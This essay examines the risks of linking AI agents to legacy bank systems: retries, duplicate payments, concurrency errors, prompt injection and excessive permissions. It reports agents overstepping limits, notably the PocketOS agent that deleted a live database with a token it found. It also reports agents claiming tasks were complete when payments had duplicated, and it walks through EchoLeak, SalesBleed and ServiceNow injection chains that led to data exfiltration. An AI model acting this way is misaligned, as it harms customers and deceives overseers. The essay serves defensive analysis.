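Screens also impose an order. Chua and colleagues describe a conventional transfer as five to eight screens, on which the customer chooses an account, enters the recipient and amount, reviews a summary and authenticates. The program behind the amount screen may not check the recipient, because an earlier screen has already done so. An agent that works through the old screens has to follow the same order. If middleware exposes each program as a separate tool, the agent can call the amount program first, and the transfer may then go through without a check on the recipient. Ryt Bank avoids this by using software outside the model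 to take every request through screening, classification, preparation and confirmation, in that order.

A code's meaning can change while its format stays the same. Suppose reason code 07 once meant "supplier invoice", but after a merger staff began to reserve it for payments that need a tax report. An agent working from the original manual would choose 07 for an ordinary invoice, and the core would accept it. Documentation is often scarce. Irrera (2017), in *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT ‘cowboys’ ride into sunset*, reported for Reuters that the original programmers rarely wrote handbooks, and *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) notes that later programmers have often modified these systems extensively without the original developers. A former bank programmer named Moseley disagrees, telling DW that COBOL is "self-documenting" and that a reader can work out what someone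 wrote 40 years ago. Both views may be right, because the code shows what the program does with 07 but not what staff now mean by it.

AI vendors have found that they need this unwritten knowledge. Maloy explains that IBM began work on its CICS agents by interviewing its own specialists, because documentation alone could not always give a model enough context. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026) describes a customer-support agent at a large European digital bank. The bank supplied more than 1,200 articles, and Gradient Labs drew another 700 facts from old support conversations, including guidance that experienced staff had never written down. Those facts concern customer service rather than the codes in a core, but they suggest that a digital bank accumulates unwritten rules too, and that an agent can recover some of them from records.

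A newer interface does not automatically give an agent the meaning of the core's codes. In January 2026 a customer complained on IBM's ideas site, in *Request for Documentation on MCP Server Function Capabilities*, that the documentation said too little about the tools that CICS offers to agents. IBM has issued an update in which those tools come with descriptions of how their inputs and results are structured. An agent can learn from such a description that a reason code has two digits, but somebody at the bank has to add what 07 means. Banks can also copy mainframe data to a cloud database, one of the options in *Mainframe modernization and AI*, by Cain, Maurno and Dovgan. An agent that reads only the copy can't damage the core, but the copy may contain the codes without the screen labels and help texts that explained them.

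The weakest of the critics' concerns seems to be that agents will send more requests than an old system expects. IBM's *Mainframe workloads* (2010) states that transaction systems must support an unpredictable number of simultaneous users. Atruvia, a German company that runs systems for more than 800 banks, handles nearly 100 billion transactions a year, or about 3,000 a second, on eight mainframes, according to IBM's *Banking on mainframe-led digital transformation for financial services*. The gateway for AI agents at Mashreq, a bank in Dubai, handles only about 4,000 requests a month, according to PYMNTS's *Mashreq’s AI Agents Cut Integration Time Up to 70%*. Agents are more likely to overwhelm the people around the core. If a supervisor reads a daily list of changed records, an agent working at several times a clerk's speed could make the list too long to read properly.

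Agents also work at any hour, so one that compares two accounts during the nightly run may find that the core has so far posted the day's payments to only one of them. Vijayakumar of Infosys Finacle, who sells a replacement for batch-oriented payment systems, told Dhruvaraj that such systems are "structurally misaligned" with agents that work in real time. Banks with mobile apps have already had to deal with customers who check their balances at night, but an agent may act on an odd balance that a customer could leave until morning.

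### How much of finance runs on COBOL

Nobody has counted how much of finance runs on COBOL, and most of the commonly cited figures come from companies that sell COBOL products or services. Irrera's Reuters article of April 2017 is the usual source for the claim that $3 trillion in daily commerce flows through COBOL systems. Irrera calls the figure an estimate but does not say who made it. IBM (2024) gives $3 billion a day, a thousand times less, which looks like an error on IBM's part.

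Writers also credit Reuters with the figure of 43%, but they disagree about what it measures. Skinner (2024), in *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?*, recalls using it in 2017 for the share of the global financial system that runs on COBOL. The same post quotes a PC Magazine column, which took the figure for "all banking systems" from a 2022 journal report. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* gives it as "over 40 percent of banks", and IBM gives it as more than 40% of online banking systems. Irrera's text contains none of these claims, and the number probably comes from a separate graphic that Reuters published with the story.

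The claim that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions is older than the Reuters story. EAConsult published it in a 2009 article for the language's 50th anniversary. EAConsult described the numbers as "unaudited" and thanked Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, and Micro Focus's public relations firm for providing them.

Estimates of how much COBOL is in use are no firmer. The blog post *5,000,000,000 per Year* (2004) reported that the head of a software-conversion company, citing the research firm Gartner, put the total at 220 billion lines, with five billion added each year. At that rate, and with little code retired, the total would have passed 300 billion by 2023. Yet Fortune (2023) still gave 220 billion as the lower end of an estimate from the software company OpenText. A sceptical post, *220 Billion Lines of COBOL?* (2009), said that vendors had been raising the number for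 at least two decades. Its writer remembered when it was 30 billion.

The upper end of OpenText's range, 800 billion lines, matches a survey commissioned by Micro Focus, which later became part of OpenText. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) explains the method. Respondents guessed how much COBOL their organisations had, and the researchers weighted the answers by confidence and scaled them up using Micro Focus's own estimates of the market. The result was 775 to 850 billion lines. *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of ‘Legacy’ Assets* (Woodie, 2022) points out that the researchers did not disclose how many people had responded.

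Michael Abbott, head of banking at the consulting firm Accenture, told Fortune that the core systems of "the vast majority of major banks" run on COBOL. IBM says that 92 of the world's top 100 banks keep their core systems on mainframes, though mainframes also run other languages. TechRound cites a survey of 200 UK banks in which 16% still used software from the 1960s and nearly 40% ran code from the 1970s, but these figures measure the software's age, not its language. Together, these sources make it likely that COBOL cores are common at large banks, but they do not support a precise percentage.

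### Agents that read and agents that write

Adoption figures for agents have a similar weakness. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking* cites University of Cambridge research in which 52% of financial institutions were actively adopting agentic AI, but that figure does not separate agents that only read data from agents that also write it.

The agents closest to old cores mostly read data. IBM's CICS agents help staff diagnose faults. A user enters an error code, and the agent looks up the documentation, queries CICS for details of the transaction and suggests a cause. Maloy describes the queries as read-only. Another IBM product, z/OS Connect, puts modern interfaces in front of mainframe programs, and since October 2025 it has been able to offer them to agents as tools (IBM, 2025). In *Supercharge Your AI Agent with Live Mainframe Data Using z/OS Connect*, Smithson (2025) demonstrates an agent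 that reads customer and policy data to assess an insurance claim. z/OS Connect could also offer agents tools that do more than read, such as one that makes payments, if the bank's existing interface can do so.

Banks are buying similar agents for investigations. FIS, a banking software supplier, is working with the AI company Anthropic on an agent that gathers evidence from a bank's core systems for money-laundering investigators. FX News Group's *FIS collaborates with Anthropic to bring agentic AI to banking* names BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first users. At b1BANK in the United States, agents will assess deposit and loan files for staff to review, according to The Paypers' *b1BANK and Covecta deploy agentic AI across banking workflows*.

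Some agents are harder to classify as read-only or writing. FF News reports that a large unnamed bank uses an agent from the software company Temenos to automate more than 20% of its sanctions alerts. If the agent can close an alert and a payment then goes ahead, closing the alert has the effect of a write, even though the agent never changes a balance.

Ryt Bank has the best-documented agent that writes to a bank's systems. It had more than 50,000 users when Chua and colleagues described it. The agent extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference from a message or a photographed bill. The bank's other software then checks the balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules, and the customer approves, edits or declines the payment. But Ryt is a new bank that designed its systems around AI, and Chua and colleagues do not describe a COBOL core.

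Vendors of newer cores also offer tools that write to the core. Nymbus (2026) released 19 tools in April 2026, including ones that move money and control debit cards, and lets each bank decide which need human approval. In May, Mambu's *Powering agentic banking* (2026) advertised a process in which an agent opens an account and makes the first transaction. N3XT (2026), a bank built on blockchain technology, announced in July that agents could draft payments for a second party to approve. None of these product announcements gives an error rate.

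There is much less evidence of agents writing to COBOL cores. Kastle's collections agent can process payments, but PYMNTS does not report how many it has made, and banks give such agents more access only when their performance justifies it. At Mashreq, the 4,000 monthly requests reach banking and payment systems, but the published total does not separate queries from changes. The $15.00 payment therefore illustrates a risk that banks are approaching, but there is no public record yet of an agent causing such a loss on a COBOL core.

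Agents may also reach the core through the people who operate it. In *Hello Mainframe How are you today?*, Toews and Winchester present tools that let an AI assistant list jobs, read files and submit batch jobs. The Open Mainframe Project, which develops open-source mainframe software, proposes an agent that investigates failed overnight jobs and suggests or carries out a fix. The work is at an early stage. An agent's mistake with a batch job could affect far more than one payment, because a single job may update millions of records. An agent that restarts a failed job needs to know which records the core has already updated.

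## Retries, partial failures and actions that cannot be undone

Suppose an overnight job that adds interest to a million accounts stops after 600,000. If an agent restarts the job from the beginning, 600,000 accounts receive interest twice, and if it does nothing, 400,000 receive none. Database designers found a good solution decades ago for work inside one system, but agents often work across several.

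### What a transaction guarantees

A transaction is a group of actions that a system treats as a single unit. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) gives it three properties. Atomicity means that either all the actions take effect or none do. Consistency means that the transaction obeys the system's rules, such as debits equalling credits. Durability means that once the transaction commits (becomes final), a later failure cannot erase it.

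Many systems use a log to undo failed transactions and recover committed changes. When a program changes a balance from $5,000 to $3,500, the system also writes both values to storage that survives a crash. If the transaction fails halfway, the system restores the old value. If a disk later loses the committed balance, the system can rebuild it from the new value in the log. The system also hides a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. Otherwise, a second transaction could act on the new balance and become final before the system restores the old one.

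Some actions, such as a cash machine paying out banknotes, cannot be undone. Gray calls these "real" actions. The system holds them back until the transaction commits, and numbers them so that after a crash it can work through the list again and discard duplicates. The numbers make the actions idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

### From rollback to compensation

Gray also gave an example in which the transaction concept "crumbles". A travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel room with three companies, and each company treats its booking as a complete transaction. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent cannot restore the old values in the airline's database and has to cancel the booking instead.

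In principle the three companies could commit together through a two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks every participant whether it is ready and tells them to commit only if all agree. But a participant that has agreed can no longer withdraw on its own, and an airline has little reason to hold a seat on those terms while a customer chooses a hotel. Long transactions are also hard to run, and an AI agent may spend minutes on a task. Transactions at the largest banks and airlines in 1981 lasted a second or two, and Gray warned that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever, rise with the fourth power of transaction size.

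In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing long transactions into a sequence of short ones that commit separately. If one fails, the system runs compensating transactions for those already completed. For example, if a system has booked a flight and a car for a trip but finds the hotel full, it cancels the car and then the flight. Until then, other programs can see and act on the bookings.

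*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* notes that compensation reverses the meaning of an action but may not restore the original state. The airline may keep a fee or have already turned away another passenger. But compensation can correct mistakes that rollback cannot. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) considers transactions that passed the system's checks but turned out to be wrong for reasons outside the system. The $15.00 payment for a $1,500.00 invoice is one such transaction. The core has no failed transaction to roll back, so staff must send another $1,485.00.

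*Planarian* (2026) applies compensation to AI agents. Software between the agent and its tools prepares and logs a compensating action for each request, so that it can later run these actions in reverse order. It rejects any request that it cannot compensate. This rule is sensible for many office tasks, but applied strictly, it would prevent an agent from sending an email, deleting live data that has no backup or making most payments to other banks. Mandl and colleagues suggest that such effects may need a check before they happen.

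### A payment that posts twice

Suppose a customer has $5,000 and owes a supplier $1,500. The bank's middleware accepts payment requests that include a line of reference text. To detect repeats, it uses a hash function to turn each request into a short code, which serves as an idempotency key. It passes requests with new keys to the core. When a key repeats, it returns the earlier result and posts nothing.

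1. The caller requests the payment with the reference "Invoice 4471". The key is 8c1f. The core posts the payment, and the balance falls to $3,500.00.
2. The network loses the reply, so the caller sees only a timeout.
3. A fixed program resends the identical request. The key is again 8c1f, and the balance stays at $3,500.00.
4. An agent writes the request afresh, with the reference "Payment for invoice 4471". The key is now 2b90, so the core posts a second payment, and the balance falls to $2,000.00.

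A person would read both references as the same, but they produce different keys. Like the $15.00 payment, this is an invented example of the failure that premise 3 depends on. The duplicate check was safe when the caller always repeated itself exactly.

Such failures could be rare and still expensive. If the bank makes 10,000 of these payments a day, loses one reply in 1,000, and the agent rewords three retries in ten, there will be three duplicate payments a day. These would be worth $4,500 in total, or $1.1 million over 250 working days. A trial of 100 payments would have only a 3% chance of producing a duplicate.

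Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, also compute keys from content, together with the agent's identity, the type of action and a time interval. Their design largely avoids the rewording problem because software outside the model resends the original request after checking that it did not take effect. The protection could still fail if this software stopped retrying and the model then wrote a new request. The time interval can also cause errors. If it were an hour, a retry at 10:01 of a payment sent at 9:59 would get a new key, and two genuine payments with the same text at 10:05 and 10:50 would count as one.

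A better solution is for software outside the model to issue one key for each intended action. When someone approves invoice 4471, the payment software creates an arbitrary key, say P-90317, and stores it with the invoice. It attaches that key to every attempt to pay the invoice, whatever the agent writes. A deliberate second payment needs a second approval, which creates a second key.

The bank must also record the key and the payment in the same transaction, or a crash between the two could still allow a duplicate. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related flaw in a draft of the payment protocol MPP. The software updates the amount spent before it replies, so a retry after a lost reply can count the cost twice. The paper also found that ACP, a protocol for agents that make purchases, requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version.

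### What agents do when no reply arrives

Current models handle a lost reply better than the agent in the example. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks such as charging customers, sending email and opening support tickets. Across 25,930 runs, Li used simulated services, injected faults and compared each agent's work with a ledger of what had happened. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models did so in 18%.

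The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve.

Checking before a retry does not help if the first request is late rather than lost. Suppose an agent sends a payment at 10:00:00 and gets a timeout. At 10:00:30 it checks the account, finds no payment and sends another. At 10:01:30 the first request posts. In tests with this kind of delay, the six frontier models created duplicates in 56% of runs.

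Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known limit on how long a request can take. Until a late request posts, the agent cannot distinguish it from one that has vanished, so an agent that would eventually retry a vanished request will also retry one that is late enough. Waiting longer helps, but when Li made some delays very long, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84% of runs. Attaching keys automatically gave the right result in 94% of runs, and runs took 1.5 minutes on average.

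The table shows how often four of the models created duplicates when only a few services accepted keys, and when all of them did.

| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch succeeded before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
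| It was still in progress after a timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents generally used keys when they could. In 432 retries of late requests, they reused the original key and created no duplicates. In two other retries, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries created duplicates. Li therefore recommends that the software around the model set one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. Such software would also help after a crash. In *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored from a saved state repeated a payment under a new reference in all ten trials.

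Software that follows fixed rules can also cause duplicates. When Li added a layer that automatically resent requests after timeouts and server errors, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Most of the services had no idempotency keys, so they could not detect that an identical request was a repeat. Duplicate payments are therefore mainly caused by missing keys, whether the caller is an agent or fixed software. An agent adds to the problem when it can change the key or the text from which software computes it.

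Agents that check whether an action worked can be misled by an old system's slow or incomplete records. Li found that when frontier models had no way to check, they duplicated the action in 13% of runs and usually asked a human. When they could check, they duplicated it in about 30% of runs, often trusting a record that did not yet show the first request.

### How an early mistake spreads

The duplicate payment left the customer with $2,000.00. Suppose a $2,500.00 rent payment is due the next morning. The core rejects it and charges a $35.00 fee. A second agent, assigned to keep the customer's bills paid, moves $535.00 from a savings account to cover the rent, and the customer loses a bonus for leaving the savings untouched. Each step after the duplicate payment is correct given the balance at that point. If the supplier returns the $1,500.00, that does not reverse the fee or restore the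 bonus.

Knowing which later actions depended on the wrong balance would help. Gray describes an early proposal to record such dependencies so that a correction could pass from each transaction to the next. But a researcher at Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. When the later actions take place in other companies' systems, there may be no shared record at all.

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how errors add up over a long task. If each step has probability p of being right, and the steps are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 20, it is 82%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be for a given success rate s:

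n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, a task can run to about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy can allow much longer tasks. But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, and the study found that real models depart from both assumptions.

The formula can underestimate the success rate because errors cluster. In 100 tasks of 20 steps each, 99% accuracy per step means 20 errors. If the errors are independent, about 82 tasks will contain none, compared with 98 if the errors come in groups of ten because one wrong record causes errors in the steps after it. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes also do better than the formula predicts.

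Assuming the same accuracy at every step can also be too optimistic. If accuracy is 99% for the first ten steps but drops to 95% for the last ten, as the task becomes longer and harder to follow, the chance of a perfect run is 54%, compared with 82% if accuracy had stayed at 99%.

When errors cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks fail, but each failure does more damage. A bank should therefore test whole tasks and count the wrong records as well as the failed tasks.

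### Several agents sharing one record

Mistakes can also happen when two agents work at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, June 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the customer changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June. A database can protect each read or write, but it does not normally lock the record while a language model generates text.

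Khan calls this "stale generation" and describes three other anomalies. An agent may call a tool that was removed after the agent chose it, an agent's work may survive even though another agent has cancelled a result that the work relied on, or a set of actions may take effect in the wrong order. Khan precisely defined all four, wrote programs to detect them, and used computer-checked proofs to confirm that the detectors match their specifications. The detector for cancelled results can raise false alarms when it has only a basic log.

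Khan then ran the detectors on sessions with real models. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions in which agents shared a workspace, but in none of 500 sessions without one. It was also absent from 600 public records of agent systems, though few of these had agents reading and changing shared data in a way that could produce it. The anomaly therefore seems to depend mostly on how engineers connect the agents.

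Using an old value did not always make an agent's result worse. Khan reran some agents with the current value to see whether their decisions would change. An agent that reviewed a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, one that resolved support tickets in 18 of 33, and one that wrote its own text in none of 100.

Actions in the wrong order are easier to miss. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component that starts all the tool calls in a single model reply at the same time. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, ending with letting in live traffic. GPT-4o-mini put several calls into one reply in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps finished out of order. In some cases, traffic was let in before the database existed. The conversation log always listed the results in the intended order, so staff who read it would see nothing wrong. Running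 the calls one after another removed the fault, and Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided it by making one call at a time. The delays were simulated, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this happens in real systems.

Software can also prevent stale generation by checking, before it saves an agent's work, that the values the agent read have not changed, and making the agent start again if they have. In the clearest comparison, this check used about 8% more tokens. Locking the record while the agent works cost up to 2.3 times as much as no protection. A bank could add the check to an old core banking system by having its middleware reject a change if the balance no longer matches the one the agent read.

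Khan's formal model assumes that an agent's input determines its output, which is not true of most agents in use. The proofs still apply to recorded sequences of reads and writes, however they arose. The assumption matters when someone infers from such a record that the agent would have acted differently with current data, because its output might have changed even with the same data. Khan does not estimate how often these anomalies occur in commercial systems.

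### When flexibility hides a failure

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that varying behaviour makes agents more reliable. An agent changes its route because conditions change, but its goal stays the same. If a service rejects a request because the required format has changed, the agent can read the error message and correct the request. It can search for a file that has moved, and if an error message contains the information it needed, it can use that information and carry on. Fixed code would often stop in all three situations.

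The essay includes no measurements, but Li's results support part of its argument. When a request had never taken effect, the agents completed the task in 99% of runs and created duplicates in 0.6%. This ability is especially useful with old systems, whose formats and file locations are often poorly documented.

Retrying after an error can be dangerous because the error may be a reason to stop. Suppose the core rejects a retry with the message "duplicate reference". The agent can correctly report success if it recognises the message as proof of the first payment, but if it treats the message as a formatting problem, it will change the reference and pay twice. GitHub Next recommends both kinds of response, and the right one depends on why the core rejected the request.

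An agent can cause harm by finding a substitute for a missing file. Suppose tonight's payment file is absent because an earlier job failed. The agent finds last night's file in an archive, sees that the format is right and submits it, so the bank pays every supplier on the list again. A fixed program would have stopped with "file not found". Gray calls components "fail-fast" if they either work properly or detect a failure and do nothing. If an agent works around the failures that a fail-fast system detects, the system can behave as if it had not detected them.

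Staff may not learn of the problem from the agent either. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. Added safeguards can make an agent less cautious. Li told GPT-6 Sol that other software would check before any identical retry, though that software could not see late requests either. With this information, the model asked a human for help in 3% of late-request runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

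A bank can keep much of the benefit by deciding in advance which errors an agent may work around. A changed screen layout or a moved help page is usually harmless. A duplicate reference, a missing payment file or a total that does not balance should stop the process until someone has found the cause. Software outside the model should enforce that rule, because an agent that misunderstands an error may also misjudge whether the rule applies.

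## Misdirected instructions and excessive permissions

In the examples so far, agents made mistakes while pursuing the right goal. An agent can also pursue a stranger's goal if it acts on an instruction it reads in an email or a customer record. Either way, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

### Why a model can mistake data for a command

Older software usually keeps commands and data separate. In the 31-character payment record, the core treats characters 21 to 29 as the amount, whatever they contain. It may reject them, but it won't execute them as a command.

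Web programmers often broke this separation by accident. Many websites look up records with a command in SQL, the standard database language, and some pasted a visitor's text directly into the command. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL could then change what the command did. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this attack, called SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value even if it looks like SQL. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

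A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and all of them affect the scores for the next token. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that should be only data acts as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the model but writes something it will later read, such as a web page or a CV. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough for such an attack, that the injected text may be invisible to a person, and that it can also arrive in a tool's reply.

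Developers try to restore the distinction. One Microsoft method marks outside text, for example by placing a special character between all the words, and tells the model not to obey marked text. Another uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, for instance by blocking the route through which data would leave. Microsoft prefers such guarantees, but says that detecting every injection deterministically is an open research problem. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

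### From an email to an action

A harmless example shows how an outsider's text can turn into an action with an employee's rights.

1. An outsider emails a bank employee about a trade fair. One sentence, meant for any software that reads the message, asks for the fair to go into the team's calendar.
2. The employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email.
3. Software combines the employee's request and the text of the emails into one prompt.
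4. The model generates a summary, and also a tool call that creates a calendar entry.
5. The calendar software checks the agent's credentials. They are the employee's, and the employee may edit the team's calendar, so it accepts the entry.

The only result is a stray calendar entry, but someone with no account at the bank has changed an internal record, and the change is logged as the employee's. The calendar's permission check worked as designed. If the agent also had a tool for changing suppliers' bank details, the same five steps could cost the bank money.

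Security engineers call the agent in this example a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy writes that Tymshare allowed a compiler, a program that translates users' code, to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

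The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. This failure, of the kind premise 3 describes, happened decades before language models.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who had no capability for the billing file could not direct output there. The compiler would use a separate capability to write its statistics.

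This fix is harder to apply to agents. A programmer can make a compiler use the right authority for each task, but an agent has to work out from the text whose request it is carrying out, and prompt injection interferes with that. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do. The post cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the example, the agent would lose the right to edit the calendar as soon as it read the outsider's email.

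The rule would work, but it would also stop the agent from adding a real appointment that a client had proposed by email, and tasks like that are a large part of an assistant's value. BNY's agent has a milder version of the problem. People outside the bank write the addresses it reads, so an address could in principle contain an instruction, but the agent can only propose a correction to a reviewer.

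### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's data. In the attack, which they named EchoLeak, an outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and produced an answer that caused the employee's application to send data to the attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to click on anything.

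According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, any files and messages it had fetched, and the names of the user and organisation. Copilot could read whatever the employee could. That permission was reasonable for answering the employee's questions, but the attack made Copilot use it for someone else.

Microsoft's defences included a classifier for injected instructions and a filter for outgoing links, but the attack evaded each of them in turn, according to Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Aim rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft said nobody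 had exploited the flaw. Aim also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it worked on a commercial product, although it had no known victims.

Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. In its short summary, Aim mentions that organisations can label sensitive data or stop Copilot from using external email. In its longer account, on the Cato Networks (2025) website, it says that, as far as it knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Either way, Aim thought the default settings had probably left most organisations at risk.

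Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise "special elements", the general category for injection flaws. This groups it with SQL injection, a comparison David C warns against. A programmer can list the characters that have a special meaning in SQL, but any ordinary sentence in an email might work as an instruction to a model.

### Similar flaws in 2026

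Researchers have continued to find such flaws in Copilot. Varonis, which discovered one called SearchLeak, wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's website that it could expose emails, security codes, calendar entries and files after a user clicked a single link. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and states in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully mitigated the flaw. In December 2026, nearly eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more zero-click methods, together named ReLeak.

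Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, had a similar problem. Companies can put a form on a public website that adds whatever a visitor enters to those records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how researchers at Zenity Labs placed instructions in such a form. When a Salesforce agent later processed the record, it followed the instructions, looked up company names and deal sizes, and sent them out of the system. The attacker needed no Salesforce account. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce fixed them on 18 August by repairing a filter on outgoing links. Zenity published its findings in September under the name SalesBleed.

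SalesBleed is some of the better evidence for premise 3. The form was much safer when only people and ordinary programs read its entries, and it became dangerous when Salesforce's customers added an agent, although the form hadn't changed. Salesforce is far newer than a COBOL core, but a core holds similar text. The reference line on a payment can contain almost anything the payer types, and COBOL programs can copy it from record to record without acting on what it says. An agent investigating the payment would read that line as part of its prompt.

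Permissions can be harder to control when several agents work together. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, put an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage such requests. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents, which could read customer records and send email. An agent with few permissions could therefore cause a leak through agents that have more. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. It updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow's response is partly reasonable, since the feature is meant to pass work between agents. But customers who never chose the feature may not know that a ticket can cause agents to call on one another in this way.

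Most of these cases come from security researchers' tests, so they show that attacks can succeed but not how often. Benchmarks such as *AgentRedBench* (2026) test agents connected to business software, but a good score can be misleading. If an agent resists 99.9% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In Microsoft's public contest to test defences against injection, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts. A bank should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and choose the agent's permissions accordingly.

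### The PocketOS deletion

An agent with broad permissions can also do serious damage without any attacker. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

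*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the fullest account. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

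To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's software accepted the token. In nine seconds, the software deleted the volume and its backups. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using.

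The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

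Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, reports that PocketOS was running again with all its data. The agent's deletion request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to PocketOS, according to the account, but Railway still held data that PocketOS could not see, and it keeps a separate set of backups at another site in case of a disaster.

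### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, yet the agent still sent the request. When Crane asked why, the model listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which Crane calls a confession. Futurism cautions that Crane's account depends heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, which is not fully reliable. A model generates such an explanation afterward, as it generates any other text, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The request itself is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on it.

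The rules were instructions in a prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", a line that The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* also quotes.

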